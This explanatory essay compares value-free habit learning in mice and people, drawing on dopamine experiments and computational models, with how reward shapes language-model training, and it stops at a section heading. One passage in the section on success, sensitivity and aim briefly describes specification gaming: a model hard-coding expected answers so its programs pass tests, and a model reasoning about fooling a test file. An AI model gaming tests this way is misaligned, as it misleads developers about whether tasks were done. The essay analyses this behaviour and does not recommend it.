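# Habits without values and AI training: does learned behavior track reward?

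## What it means for learned behavior to track reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. The outcome of an action changes how likely the learner is to repeat it. The term covers both algorithms in computer science and theories of how animals and people learn, and the two fields have borrowed from each other for decades. People in both often say that behavior trained with reward tracks the reward, meaning roughly that the learner ends up doing what brings reward. Some neuroscientists, however, hold that habits form because an animal repeated an action, with no record of whether the action was rewarded. If they are right, the claim is at best incomplete for animals and should be re-examined for AI systems, which developers also train with reward.

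### Policy, reward and value

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a short burst of tones, and then choose a port on the left or the right. One port (say, the left) gave a reward after mostly high tones, and the other after mostly low ones.

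The mouse's *policy* is the rule in its brain that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At first the mouse goes left about half the time whatever it hears; after training it nearly always goes left after high tones. The *reward* is the outcome that determines which behavior learning strengthens, here a drop of water. A *value* is a learned estimate of the future reward that an action or situation will bring. The learner receives reward from outside but builds its values from experience, and those values can be wrong or out of date.

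Values improve through the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Count a drop of water as 1 and a dry port as 0. A simple rule then moves the value a fixed fraction α of the way toward what happened:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

If α is 0.1 and the mouse values going left at 0.5, a drop of water produces an error of +0.5 and the value rises to 0.55. Once the value has climbed to 0.9, another drop produces an error of only +0.1, so learning slows down as the mouse comes to expect water. A dry port at that point produces an error of −0.9.

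*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces this idea to experiments such as Leon Kamin's on "blocking". After Kamin's rats had learned that one cue predicted an outcome, he added a second cue, and they learned nothing about it. Learning evidently required the outcome to be unexpected, not just paired with the cue. In the 1990s Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that the activity of most of the dopamine neurons they recorded in the midbrains of monkeys was much like a reward prediction error. The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and no differently when a fully expected one came. Later work found many dopamine neurons that do not fit this pattern, including some that respond to movement.

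As an AI example, suppose a developer wants a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece, to write working programs. The model receives a task, such as sorting a list of dates, and writes a program. Software runs the program against a set of tests and returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The policy is the network, which assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given the text so far. A value would be an estimate, made partway through writing, of the reward the finished program will earn. Some training methods train a second network to make such estimates, and others do without them.

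### How a language model is made

In outline, developers train a language model in three stages and score the model's own behavior only in the last. In the first stage, the network learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. At each step, the training software compares the network's predictions with the piece of text that came next, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that piece slightly more probable. The resulting *base model* can plausibly continue a half-written program, but the continuation may include bugs because the collection contains plenty of buggy code.

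The second stage is *behavior cloning*, which means training a policy to predict, and so reproduce, recorded actions. Developers gather examples of the answers they want, and the software applies the same prediction rule to them. Training raises the probability of a bad solution included by mistake as much as that of a good one, so the quality of the result depends on whoever chose the examples.

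Developers then train the model with reward, usually by some form of *policy gradient*, a family of methods that makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to how well they scored. Suppose the model writes eight programs for the date-sorting task and two of them pass. The software computes an *advantage* for each program, which is its score minus a baseline, usually the average score. The average here is 0.25, so each passing program has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The software then adjusts the weights to make the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less so. If all eight had passed, every advantage would be zero and the scores would not change the weights. Like the reward prediction error, the advantage compares an outcome with an expectation. Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's action probabilities depart from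 those of an earlier policy, the *reference policy*.

In this procedure, the training software uses the score to adjust the model's weights. The model need not receive the score as input, and its weights stay fixed once training ends. Reward can therefore shape a language model thoroughly without leaving in it any estimate of reward that it uses when it writes. Whether a given model has formed such an estimate anyway is an empirical question.

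### Habits as stored values and habits as repetition

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. An animal performs a goal-directed action to get an outcome and stops when the outcome loses its value, whereas a situation triggers a habit more or less directly. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe how researchers came to map this distinction onto two kinds of algorithm. Goal-directed action became "model-based" learning, which uses knowledge of how the environment works to predict where an action will lead. Habit became "model-free" learning, which chooses between actions based on the rewards that followed them in the past. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate, called a cached value, for each action in each situation, and favors the action with the highest value. This explains why habits adjust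 slowly. If going left stops bringing a mouse the reward it used to, the cached value of going left falls only after the mouse has gone left and received less than before, probably many times.

The standard way to detect a habit is the *devaluation test*, which makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the trained action continues. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. All the mice worked up to a schedule on which a press produced a drink only after a varying delay, 30 seconds on average. One group spent two days on that schedule and the other spent seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavor it had worked for, and before another it had the other flavor, to control for the effect of a full stomach. Each mouse then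 had ten minutes with the lever but no drink, so that it could not learn anything new about the results of pressing. The mice with two days on the schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, while those with seven days pressed about as much after either flavor. Extra training does not always have this effect in animals, and more repetition did not make responses more habitual in the human experiments of *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*.

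This insensitivity shows that pressing no longer depends on the drink's current value, but it doesn't show what pressing does depend on. The mouse would keep pressing if it had cached a value during training, or if seeing the lever triggered pressing directly, with no value attached.

The bare link between situation and response is the older idea. Edward Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911) proposed two laws of learning. By the law of effect, satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, and discomfort weakens it. By the law of exercise, the connection grows stronger the more often the animal makes the response in that situation. Thorndike allowed that an indifferent response made often might prevail over a satisfying one made rarely. Ormrod (2008) recounts that John Watson, another early behaviorist, proposed a "law of frequency" similar to the law of exercise.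 Thorndike later lost faith in the law of exercise. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, describes experiments from around 1930 in which blindfolded people tried to draw four-inch lines hundreds of times without being told how accurate they were. Their most common line lengths did not become more common, as the law of exercise would predict, but their accuracy improved when they were given feedback. Thorndike concluded that repetition mattered mainly because it gave the law of effect opportunities to operate.

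Hearst also stresses that, in the law of effect, satisfaction was never part of what the animal learned. It strengthened the link between situation and response, leaving the animal inclined to respond but not expecting anything. Reward can thus cause a behavior without being part of its content. Many psychologists still hold a version of this view. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes the standard picture as one in which repetition builds the link and reward affects how fast it forms.

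*Habits without Values*, by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, presents a computational model of *value-free habits*, which are tendencies to act that grow stronger each time an animal takes the action in a given situation, whatever the outcome. The teaching signal is the *action prediction error*, the difference between the action taken and how strongly it was predicted in that situation. If a mouse's habit system predicts "left" with strength 0.6 and the mouse goes left, the error is 0.4, whether or not the mouse gets water. Greenstreet and colleagues argue that movement-related dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region of the mouse brain, carries this signal.

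When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner with only value-free habits, it never mastered the tone task because it kept repeating its own random choices. When they paired it with a second system that learned from reward, it took over choices that the second system had first made to get water, and the pair learned faster than the reward-driven system alone. In Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the research, compares this to a regular at a sandwich shop who once weighed up the menu and now orders the usual. At the time of that announcement, the team was still testing whether habits require the action prediction error.

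### Success, sensitivity and aim

The regular at the sandwich shop gets a good lunch, but whether the ordering "tracks reward" depends on which of three things the phrase means. *Success* means that the behavior earns high reward where the learner trained. *Sensitivity* means that the behavior changes when the reward changes, either at once, as a devaluation test requires, or after further feedback. *Aim* means that the learner chooses actions because they bring reward. The three often occur together, but any of them can hold alone, so evidence of one doesn't establish another.

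Success does not require either of the other two. Imagine an expert mouse that goes left after high tones because of a bare link between the tone and the movement. It collects water on nearly every trial, but nothing in its choice refers to water, so it still goes left after drinking its fill. Such behavior can lose reward when the rules change. In a further test by Manusky and colleagues, a free drink arrived every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock. The overtrained mice pressed more than the briefly trained ones and received fewer drinks. A language model can be in the expert mouse's position. Suppose training has made it good at writing programs that pass the tests, and the developer then decides that long programs should lose points. If training has stopped and no prompt mentions the new rule, the model keeps writing long programs.

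Behavior can be sensitive to reward without succeeding at earning it. Suppose a mouse repeats its last choice if it brought water and switches if it did not, in a session where the water changes sides on every trial. Each outcome determines the mouse's next choice, yet it earns at most one drop, because after the first trial it always chooses the side that had water on the previous trial. The rule also involves no expectation of water, so the behavior lacks aim as well. Similarly, a language model early in training may face programming tasks that are far too hard for it. If one program in a hundred passes the tests, the training software makes that program more likely. If the tests changed, continued training would push the model toward different programs. The model's behavior responds to reward throughout, through updates applied from outside, while its average score stays close to zero.

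Aim is the hardest of the three to observe and the easiest to assume when the other two are present. A mouse that has learned the tones the wrong way round might go left because it expects water there. If a drug then prevented it from learning anything new, its choices would stay the same however the experimenter moved the water. That mouse has aim but neither success nor sensitivity. Likewise, a language model might work out, in writing, how to fool a test file that the scoring software never opens. It would be acting for the sake of the score but scoring nothing, and an unannounced change in the scoring would not change what it wrote.

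The reverse case causes more confusion in practice. In *specification gaming*, a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend, such as by hard-coding the expected answers so that its program passes the tests without solving the task. Training may have strengthened hard-coding simply because hard-coded programs passed, just as satisfaction strengthened a response in Thorndike's animals, even though the model looks as if it is trying to maximize its score. *Reward optimization* means choosing actions because they raise the reward signal itself, and researchers dispute how far trained AI systems do this.

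Habits and AI training methods can be compared by what makes an action more likely. For a value-free habit, taking the action is enough. For behavior cloning, the action only has to appear in the training data. For a policy gradient, the model has to produce the action, and the action has to score above the baseline. But a policy gradient can strengthen only actions the model already produces, developers sometimes train models on their own earlier outputs, and a KL penalty favors the old policy whatever the score. Any of these could let past behavior influence future behavior in ways that reward does not fully control, even though the score requirement seems to tie behavior firmly to reward.

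Miller and colleagues use ideas from machine learning to explain animal behavior. Applying the idea of a value-free habit to language models is an inference in the opposite direction, and it concerns only learning rules. In the mouse, dopamine acts on connections between neurons in particular parts of the striatum, whereas in a language model, software calculates an adjustment to the network's weights. Two systems can follow similar rules about when an action gains strength without sharing a mechanism, so a result in mice bears on a language model only where their learning rules agree on the point in question.

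## A habit model in which repetition alone strengthens an action

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model has three parts. A goal-directed controller learns how much reward each action brings, a habit controller records which actions the animal takes, and an arbiter sets how much each controller influences the next choice. *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* (Collingwood, 2025) gives the equations in a reduced form with a single kind of reward.

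### The habit rule

For every action in every situation, the habit controller holds a number H, the habit strength. After each choice it updates the numbers for that situation:

H ← H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action the animal took and 0 for the others, α is a small learning rate, and a − H is the action prediction error. The rule has the same form as the one for values, except that the action replaces the reward.

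If a mouse with no habits yet chooses port A on every trial and α is 0.01, each choice closes 1% of the gap between A's habit strength and 1. A's strength after n choices is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.63 after 100 choices and 0.99 after 500. If the mouse then chooses port B on every trial, A's strength shrinks by 1% each time while B's rises from zero, and B overtakes A after about 69 trials. If the mouse had chosen A only 100 times, B would have needed about 49 trials. Training past 500 choices makes almost no further difference, because a habit strength cannot exceed 1.

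Under the value-free rule, the habit strength of A rises when the mouse goes there, even if it finds A dry, and falls only when the mouse does something else in the same situation. A cached value would fall when the mouse found A dry. Shenhav explains in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that if habits stored values, learning that an outcome had lost its value should be enough to change them.

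### Values and the arbiter

The goal-directed controller keeps a value, Q, for each action and updates it by the familiar value rule. In the full model, this controller distinguishes between kinds of reward, so it can adjust when the animal's needs change. If a lever produces chocolate drink and the mouse has just drunk its fill, the controller's estimate of the value of pressing drops at once, without any new experience of the lever, but the habit strength of pressing doesn't change.

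Miller and colleagues class model-free learning as goal-directed too, since a cached value is still an estimate of reward. Part of the case for this comes from tests in which an animal does better by not acting, such as the one in which Manusky and colleagues' mice delayed a free drink whenever they pressed. Collingwood explains that a model-free learner should learn in such a test that doing nothing is now worth more than pressing, whereas animals with strong habits tend to keep pressing. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model-free learner with a low enough learning rate would also be slow to stop.

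To mix the two controllers, the arbiter computes g, a measure of how much the reward depends on the choice of action, and h, a measure of how unevenly the habit strengths are spread. It then sets the weight on habits:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(c₁g − c₂h − c₀))

The constants c₁ and c₂ determine how strongly each measure counts, and c₀ builds in a fixed bias. The weight always lies between 0 and 1. It rises as habits grow strong and falls when much depends on which action the animal takes. Each action then gets a drive,

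D = w × b₁ × H + (1 − w) × b₂ × Q

where b₁ and b₂ are scaling constants, and the animal picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(D).

g is the standard deviation of the Q values, with each action weighted by how likely the animal is to take it. If action A is worth 0.5 and action B is worth 0, g is 0.25 for a mouse that divides its choices evenly but only 0.05 for one that chooses A 99% of the time. Consistent behavior therefore shifts control toward habits in two ways, by lowering g and by raising h. A low g also helps explain why habits form readily on schedules like the one Manusky and colleagues used, where a press produces a drink only after a delay. Pressing faster brings few extra drinks, so fast and slow pressing have similar values.

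The mouse's choices depend heavily on w, the weight given to habit. Suppose A has a habit strength of 0.99 and B of 0, but the goal-directed controller has correctly learned that A is now worth nothing and B is worth 0.5. With both scaling constants at 5 and w at 0.5, the mouse still chooses A about 77% of the time. With w at 0.2, that falls to 27%. With w fixed at 0.9, the mouse chooses A more than 98% of the time, which is enough to hold A's habit strength at about the same level even though the mouse has an accurate estimate of what each port is worth.

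### How one controller passes its choices to the other

The animal performs one action at a time, and the habit rule strengthens that action regardless of which controller favored it. Miller and colleagues treat this as crucial to the model. If the goal-directed controller keeps choosing A because A is rewarded, the habit controller also learns to choose A and can keep choosing it with little help.

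A simulated reversal illustrates the process. For 1,000 trials, choosing A yields a reward with probability 0.5 and choosing B never does, and then the reward probabilities swap. Before the swap, the goal-directed controller learns that A is better, the learner repeatedly chooses A, and the arbiter gradually shifts weight to the habit controller. Soon after the swap, the goal-directed controller learns that B is now better. The habit controller keeps favoring A and begins to favor B only long afterward, once the learner chooses B more consistently. In the meantime, the arbiter returns weight to the goal-directed controller, which helps the new values override the habit of choosing A.

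The 69 trials in the earlier example are therefore a best case, in which the mouse chooses B every time after the swap. A mouse whose habits influence its choices will keep choosing A for a while, and each of those choices strengthens the old habit.

Without another controller's choices to repeat, the habit controller cannot learn which action earns the reward. A new mouse in the tone task goes left and right at random, so the two habit strengths settle around 0.5 after either tone. If habits influence choice only weakly, the mouse keeps dividing its choices evenly, but if they influence it strongly, a chance run of left choices may lead it to go left every time. The rule does not distinguish the port with the water from the other one, so the mouse is no more likely to settle on it, and the average performance of many such mice would stay at chance. This is why the habit-only learner of Greenstreet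 and colleagues never mastered the task.

Using simulations, Miller and colleagues (2019) show that the combined model reproduces several well-known findings about habits, including insensitivity to devaluation and the tendency to repeat earlier choices in long experiments. A value-free rule can therefore produce these patterns, but whether brains use one remains open. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) did find, in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, that people's habits grew stronger with the frequency of their choices.

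In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) object to the model, citing an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions. Making one outcome worthless did not change how the rats performed the individual actions, which therefore looked habitual. But the rats performed the sequence that led to that outcome less often. Balleine and Dezfouli argue that if the sequences were habits, they were not value-free. A defender of the model could answer that the goal-directed controller chose the sequence and the habit controller supplied the steps. This fits the idea of passing choices on, but it makes the model's predictions depend on what counts as a single action, which Collingwood lists among the open questions for models of this type.

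### Transfer without an arbiter

The arbiter is demanding because it has to monitor both controllers and keep recalculating the balance between them. Other modelers have tried to do without it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) explains conflicts between habits and goals with a single process, in which habit values and goal values jointly influence a decision while it is being made. In a model by Rafal Bogacz that Collingwood also describes, an action has an intensity, such as how hard an animal presses a lever. The chosen intensity is a compromise between the one that should bring the reward and the one that habit predicts, weighted toward whichever is more certain.

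Greenstreet and colleagues removed the arbiter in a different way, and their model shows most clearly how control of an action can shift from reward to repetition. Their simulated learner has two controllers. The value-based one consists of a critic, which predicts the reward that will follow each tone, and an actor, which has a weight for each pairing of a tone with an action. The value-free one has its own weights for the same pairings. On each trial, the learner adds the two controllers' weights for each action, adds random noise, and takes the action with the higher total.

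The learner then computes two errors. The reward prediction error, based on the critic's prediction, adjusts the critic and also the actor's weight for the pairing the learner just used. The action prediction error adjusts the value-free weight for the same pairing. Both controllers thus receive a copy of the action, but only the value-based one learns from the water.

Early in training, the learner chooses both ports after each tone, so the value-free weights favor neither port and only reward can distinguish the right choice from the wrong one. The combined learner therefore does no better at first than one with the value-based controller alone. Once the actor has begun to favor left after high tones, the value-free controller starts to strengthen the same pairing, and the combined learner does better. Similarly, in mice, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant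 effect early in training but increasingly biased choices once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

The transfer of control also depends on the assumption that the actor's weights decay toward their starting level. While the water is still unexpected, reward prediction errors push the useful weights up and counteract the decay. As the critic learns to predict the water, those errors approach zero, and the actor's weights fall until they no longer favor either port. The value-free weights do not decay, so the preference remains in them. Greenstreet and colleagues switched off one controller at different stages of the simulation and found that performance depended on the value-based controller at first and on the value-free controller later. This shift happened without a separate component to compare the two controllers. Greenstreet and colleagues describe the decay as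 consistent with earlier research on the striatum, but the simulation does not show that it occurs in the brain.

After the transfer, the learner's critic still accurately predicts the water reward for each tone, but the learner goes left because of a weight built up by going left before. Finding a value estimate inside a learner is therefore not enough to show that the estimate drives its choices.

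### What the model implies for tracking reward

This kind of learner can do very well in the tone task, where the correct answers never change and a habit that preserves them can only help. But the habit controller preserves whatever choice the goal-directed controller settled on, even a mediocre one. Suppose port A gives a reward half the time and port B 80% of the time, but the mouse had bad luck on its first few visits to B. It will favor A, and the growing habit will make visits to B rarer still, so the mouse may take a long time to discover its mistake. A learner driven by values alone can make the same mistake, since it also needs to sample B to correct a wrong estimate. The habit makes the mistake harder to correct because every visit to A strengthens the habit, even when the visit brings no reward.

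Whether the learner is sensitive to reward depends on which controller is directing its actions and on how long after a change in reward it is tested. The goal-directed controller can respond to devaluation immediately and to a reversal within a modest number of trials. A change in reward affects the habit controller only indirectly. The change alters the values, the new values alter some choices, and those choices have to recur often enough to build a new habit. This can happen only while values still have some influence on what the animal does. If they lost all influence, the habit controller would keep reinforcing the same actions, and no change in reward could affect it.

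In this model, a choice has an aim to the extent that Q contributes to the drive behind it. The contribution from H refers only to the situation and the action. Aim is therefore a matter of degree, and it can fade during training without any visible change. A mouse may go left after high tones to get water on day 2, but do the same on day 20 because the tone triggers the movement. Someone who watched only its choices in an unchanging task could not tell when the shift happened.

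### Do value-free habits store value after all?

Greenstreet and colleagues argue that habits can reflect the value of actions even if reward never directly strengthened those habits. The animal first took the repeated actions in pursuit of reward, so the resulting habits can be thought of as storing the actions' long-term value. This is their answer to why evolution would produce a system that repeats past actions regardless of their results. Zhang and colleagues similarly consider it beyond doubt that habits originate in behavior that served an organism's goals, but they see little consensus about habits beyond that point.

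An advantage of storing value in this indirect form is that short runs of bad luck do not disturb it. If port A gives a reward half the time and its cached value is 0.5, ten unrewarded visits in a row would cut that value to 0.17 at a learning rate of 0.1, although the port has not changed. The habit strength would rise slightly over the same ten visits. Greenstreet and colleagues point to earlier work on primates, in which associations stored in the corresponding brain region lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. They also suggest that the habits could serve as a default policy when values are uncertain.

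This record nevertheless leaves out much of what a value contains. Suppose going left after high tones earns one drop of water and going right after low tones earns three. A mouse that always chooses correctly will build two equally strong habits, because it has repeated both actions equally often, whereas its cached values would be 1 and 3. The habits preserve which action won in each situation but not how much it was worth, so the mouse could not use them to learn which tone predicts more water. They also don't show when they are out of date. The stability that preserves correct choices through a temporary loss of reward also makes the wrong choices persist after a permanent reversal.

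Habits usually reflect past value because animals tend to repeat rewarded actions, but in this model repetition alone strengthens a habit. A mouse that went left 500 times because an experimenter had blocked the right-hand port would form just as strong a habit as one that went left 500 times for water.

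## Evidence that animals and people repeat actions regardless of outcome

If brains form value-free habits, they should contain a signal that behaves like an action prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues looked for such a signal in mice by recording dopamine, triggering its release and destroying the region that receives it. Studies of people mostly use choices to test whether people prefer options they have chosen often over equally rewarding ones, and whether they repeat their mistakes.

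### A dopamine signal for actions in mice

Greenstreet and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the tail of the striatum in ten mice and in the ventral striatum, a region associated with reward prediction errors, in seven. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose when a mouse received water and dipped when it found a port dry. In the tail, dopamine rose mainly when the mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site. It still rose with these turns when the experimenters left out the task's tone and when the mice wandered an open arena with no task. Task events accounted for about 5% of the signal's variation in the tail, compared with 31% in the ventral striatum, although these figures include long stretches between trials when nothing happened.

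The tail signal shrank over training, as an action prediction error should when the tone comes to predict the turn. A pure movement signal should stay about the same size every time the mouse makes the same turn. In nine mice, the signal fell by 1.19 standard deviations (Cohen's d) between the first and last training sessions, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Changes in the animals' speed and turning angle did not account for the decline. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound.

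The team then replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise, so trained mice had to make a well-practiced turn in response to a sound that did not yet predict it. The tail signal grew (six mice, d = 1.81). The ventral signal at the time of the sound fell (seven mice, d = 1.04), as a reward prediction error should when a new sound does not yet predict water. The noise had no significant effect on tail dopamine when mice heard it in the open arena, so the increase was probably not a reaction to novelty.

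To test whether the tail signal also depended on reward, the experimenters sometimes delivered three times the usual amount of water, or none, after a correct choice. Ventral dopamine changed as expected, but tail dopamine showed no significant response. It also did not respond when one port began to deliver triple the water partway through a session. With so few animals, these results cannot rule out a small effect. The team also excluded eight mice whose probes, aimed at the tail, had picked up responses to reward, because earlier studies had not found such responses there. The team checked six of these mice with microscopy and confirmed that the probes had missed the tail, but it excluded the other two without this confirmation.

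Because recordings alone cannot show that a signal causes learning, the team used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain while the mouse was at the central port, on trials when the tone pointed to the opposite side. The mice came to favor that opposite side (d = 1.46 in ten mice under weaker light and 2.07 in seven mice under stronger light). The bias built up over the session, and stimulation did not affect the choice on the same trial, so it seems to have affected learning rather than movement. When the team instead triggered dopamine release at the side port, as the mouse learned the outcome, no significant bias developed (d = 0.40 and 0.05). The mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it did not work as a reward or a punishment.

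Natural variation in the signal gave similar evidence. After a larger tail response, mice were more likely to repeat their choice (four mice), and their next path to the port was more like the previous one (six mice).

To test how much the tail of the striatum contributes to learning, the team destroyed it in eleven mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than ten controls (d = 2.04) and reached a lower peak performance (d = 1.70). Destroying only the dopamine neurons that project to the tail had similar effects in nine mice compared with five controls (d = 1.71 for learning speed and 2.39 for peak performance). Most of the mice still learned the task to some degree, as the two-controller model predicts. In a separate experiment, the team infused the tail during training with a drug that interferes with changes in the connections between neurons, and this impaired learning. The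 drug had no effect on mice that already knew the task, so it had not simply stopped the other mice from acting on what they had learned.

These results support a causal role for tail dopamine in learning, but the effect sizes are uncertain because the groups were small and the experimenters knew which mice had lesions. In monkeys, too, dopamine neurons that project to the corresponding region do not respond to differences in reward, and they become active before eye movements to the opposite side. But the researchers who recorded those neurons interpreted this activity as a response to what the monkeys saw rather than to the movement.

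Tail dopamine also responds to threats. Other laboratories have recorded responses there to air puffs and loud sounds and proposed that the signal is a threat prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues found both threat responses and the action signal in the same region of the same mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals, which would explain why their stimulation did not make mice avoid anything, but they did not test this. The evidence that tail dopamine is value-free therefore applies only to water rewards in this task, not to good and bad outcomes in general.

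The experiments also did not include a devaluation test. They show that the signal can strengthen a link between a sound and a movement, but they do not show that the resulting behavior would count as a habit under that test, or that habits require the signal.

### Preferring what one has chosen before

People usually choose rewarding options more often than unrewarding ones, so a later preference for an option could come from its rewards or from having chosen it often. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, separated these explanations by comparing equally rewarding options. In a typical experiment, participants learned to choose between A and B on some trials and between C and D on others. A and C were each rewarded 70% of the time, B 50% and D 20%. The experimenters then offered A and C together for the first time. Across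 three close variants of this design, 73% of 94 participants chose C. When participants saw only the outcome of the option they had picked, the preference for C was weaker and not statistically significant (63% of 49).

One established explanation is that people learn how good an option is relative to its alternative, and C had the worse alternative. Wagner and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that people chose C more often during learning because it was easier to identify as the better option, and the repetition itself made them favor it.

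To decide between these explanations, they showed participants the A–B pair 50 times and the C–D pair only 30 times. C still had the worse alternative, so relative value predicted a preference for C, whereas repetition predicted a preference for A. Only 29% of 49 participants chose C. This is good evidence against relative value as the whole explanation, but it does not completely isolate the effect of repetition. The extra trials also gave participants more information about A, so some may have preferred it because they were surer of its value. People in these experiments tended to be more certain about the value of options they had chosen often.

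The researchers also fitted a model that adds a repetition bias to ordinary value learning. It fitted better than the alternatives in 13 of 15 datasets. Nine of the 15 were new, with 351 participants in total, and six came from earlier studies. The article gives 350 participants for the earlier studies, but the sample sizes it lists add up to 305. The relative-value model did better in one of the two exceptions, and a model in which people reward themselves for picking the best available option did better in the other. The researchers had not preregistered the study, meaning they had not publicly committed to its hypotheses and analyses in advance.

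Nebe and colleagues did commit to theirs in advance, and they trained 220 people over five days. In one task, each of eight shapes had a fixed point value. Two shapes were worth five points each, but one usually appeared beside a three-point shape and the other beside a seven-point shape. Anyone trying to maximize points would choose the first about 30 times a day and the second about 10 times. The same arrangement applied to two shapes worth three points and two worth seven.

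In the final test, participants favored the shapes they had chosen more often. This effect was about a tenth as large as the effect of points (standardized coefficients of 0.22 and 2.26).

A second task involved no points. On each training trial, a colored frame showed participants which of two figures to select. For one pair, the frame indicated one figure 80% of the time and the other 20%, over 600 trials. When participants could later choose freely, they slightly favored the figure they had selected more often (coefficient 0.14, p = 0.039). Of these human experiments, this one comes closest to testing repetition without reward, although Nebe and colleagues acknowledge that following instructions may have felt rewarding.

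Other parts of the study are less favorable to the idea of value-free habits. In the task with points, the preregistered model comparison favored reward learning without a repetition component. Of 213 participants, 159 showed strong or very strong evidence for this simpler model, and only 18 showed comparable evidence for the combined model. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers then tried a version they had not preregistered for this comparison, in which a greater weight on repetition automatically meant a smaller weight on reward. This version did better in 211 participants. The conclusion about repetition thus depends heavily on how a model combines repetition with value.

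The two studies also differ on whether repetition changes how people value an option. Wagner and colleagues found that people estimated higher rewards for options they had chosen more often, even when the options paid equally (r = 0.43). Nebe and colleagues instead asked how much people liked the shapes or figures, and found no significant effect of choice frequency. Estimating rewards is different from rating liking, but it remains unclear whether repetition leaves values unchanged, as the model of Miller and colleagues assumes.

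It is also unclear how well such tasks measure what people ordinarily call habits. Nebe and colleagues gave participants four established habit tasks and the two new ones. People who seemed habitual in one task were no more likely to seem habitual in another, and none of the tasks was meaningfully related to the everyday habits people reported. Habits may be specific to situations, or the tasks may be unreliable. Either way, a repetition effect in one of these tasks is weak evidence about why people repeat actions in daily life.

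### Mistakes that people repeat

In these studies, repetition adds to the influence of value. Collins (2025) makes the bolder claim, in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, that value learning may be unnecessary to explain how people learn from reward in a widely used type of task. Collins analyzed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. Six, with 560 participants, came from versions of the same task.

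In each block of that task, participants learned which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. They saw each picture 10 to 15 times and got truthful feedback after every key press. Participants could remember the right answers for two pictures, but six began to exceed the capacity of working memory, the short-term store that holds information in mind, so they had to rely more on some slower process. Researchers had generally assumed this process was value learning.

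Collins tested that assumption by looking at mistakes. Suppose the second key is correct for a picture of a cat, and a participant has pressed the first key three times and the third key once. A value learner would have lowered its estimate of the first key further, so its next mistake should more often be the third key. A value-free habit would make the first key the more likely mistake, because the participant has pressed it more often. For each mistake, Collins counted how often the participant had already made it and how often they had made the other possible mistake for the same picture.

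When people had few pictures to learn, they tended to avoid the mistakes they had made most often. This tendency weakened as the number of pictures grew, and it was no longer detectable in four of the five datasets with six-picture blocks. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in the larger blocks tended to be ones they had made more often than the alternative. Careless responding cannot easily explain the pattern, because enough randomness to produce it would have made people much less accurate than they were. A general preference for particular keys did not explain it either.

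Collins then compared models that mix working memory with a slower process:

probability of a key = m × (memory's probability) + (1 − m) × (slow process's probability)

The weight on memory, m, falls when the number of pictures exceeds a person's capacity. The slow process was ordinary value learning in one family of models and, in another, a habit process that updated as if every outcome were a reward. Suppose a key starts at 1/3 for a given picture and the learning rate is 0.1. Pressing that key when it is wrong lowers its value to 0.30 but raises its habit strength to 0.40.

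Value learning failed to reproduce the pattern of mistakes even when Collins let it ignore errors, which would leave the key's value at 1/3. Working memory still helps people avoid some of their earlier mistakes when there are six pictures, so the model had to include something that pulled them back toward those mistakes, as a habit process does. The combination of working memory and habit fitted better than the models with value learning in all six datasets and in the seventh, in which 34 people learned from feedback that was sometimes misleading. The correct key produced positive feedback 92% of the time in some blocks of that seventh dataset and 77% in others.

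However, the habit process in the best-fitting model is not completely independent of outcomes. Pressing a key strengthens the habit of pressing it whether the response was right or wrong, but the model allows a smaller increase after an error. Collins's results therefore support a process that strengthens habits after both success and failure, but leave open whether the increases are equal.

They also do not show that people lack value learning. Collins tested a model with all three processes, and although adding value learning did not improve the fit, the larger model could reproduce the pattern of mistakes. Collins says that the data cannot rule out value learning, and that it might be more evident in other experiments. A form of value learning that nobody has yet tried on these data might also explain the mistakes. Brain imaging has found signals resembling reward prediction errors in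 people doing this kind of task. One explanation Collins considers is that the brain learns values but they contribute little to these choices. Values similarly contributed little to the choices of the trained learner that Greenstreet and colleagues simulated.

Another limitation is that the blocks are short. A tendency that forms within 15 presentations of a picture may follow the same rule as a habit that takes months to develop, but the experiments do not show this.

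### How a habit process comes to resemble reward learning

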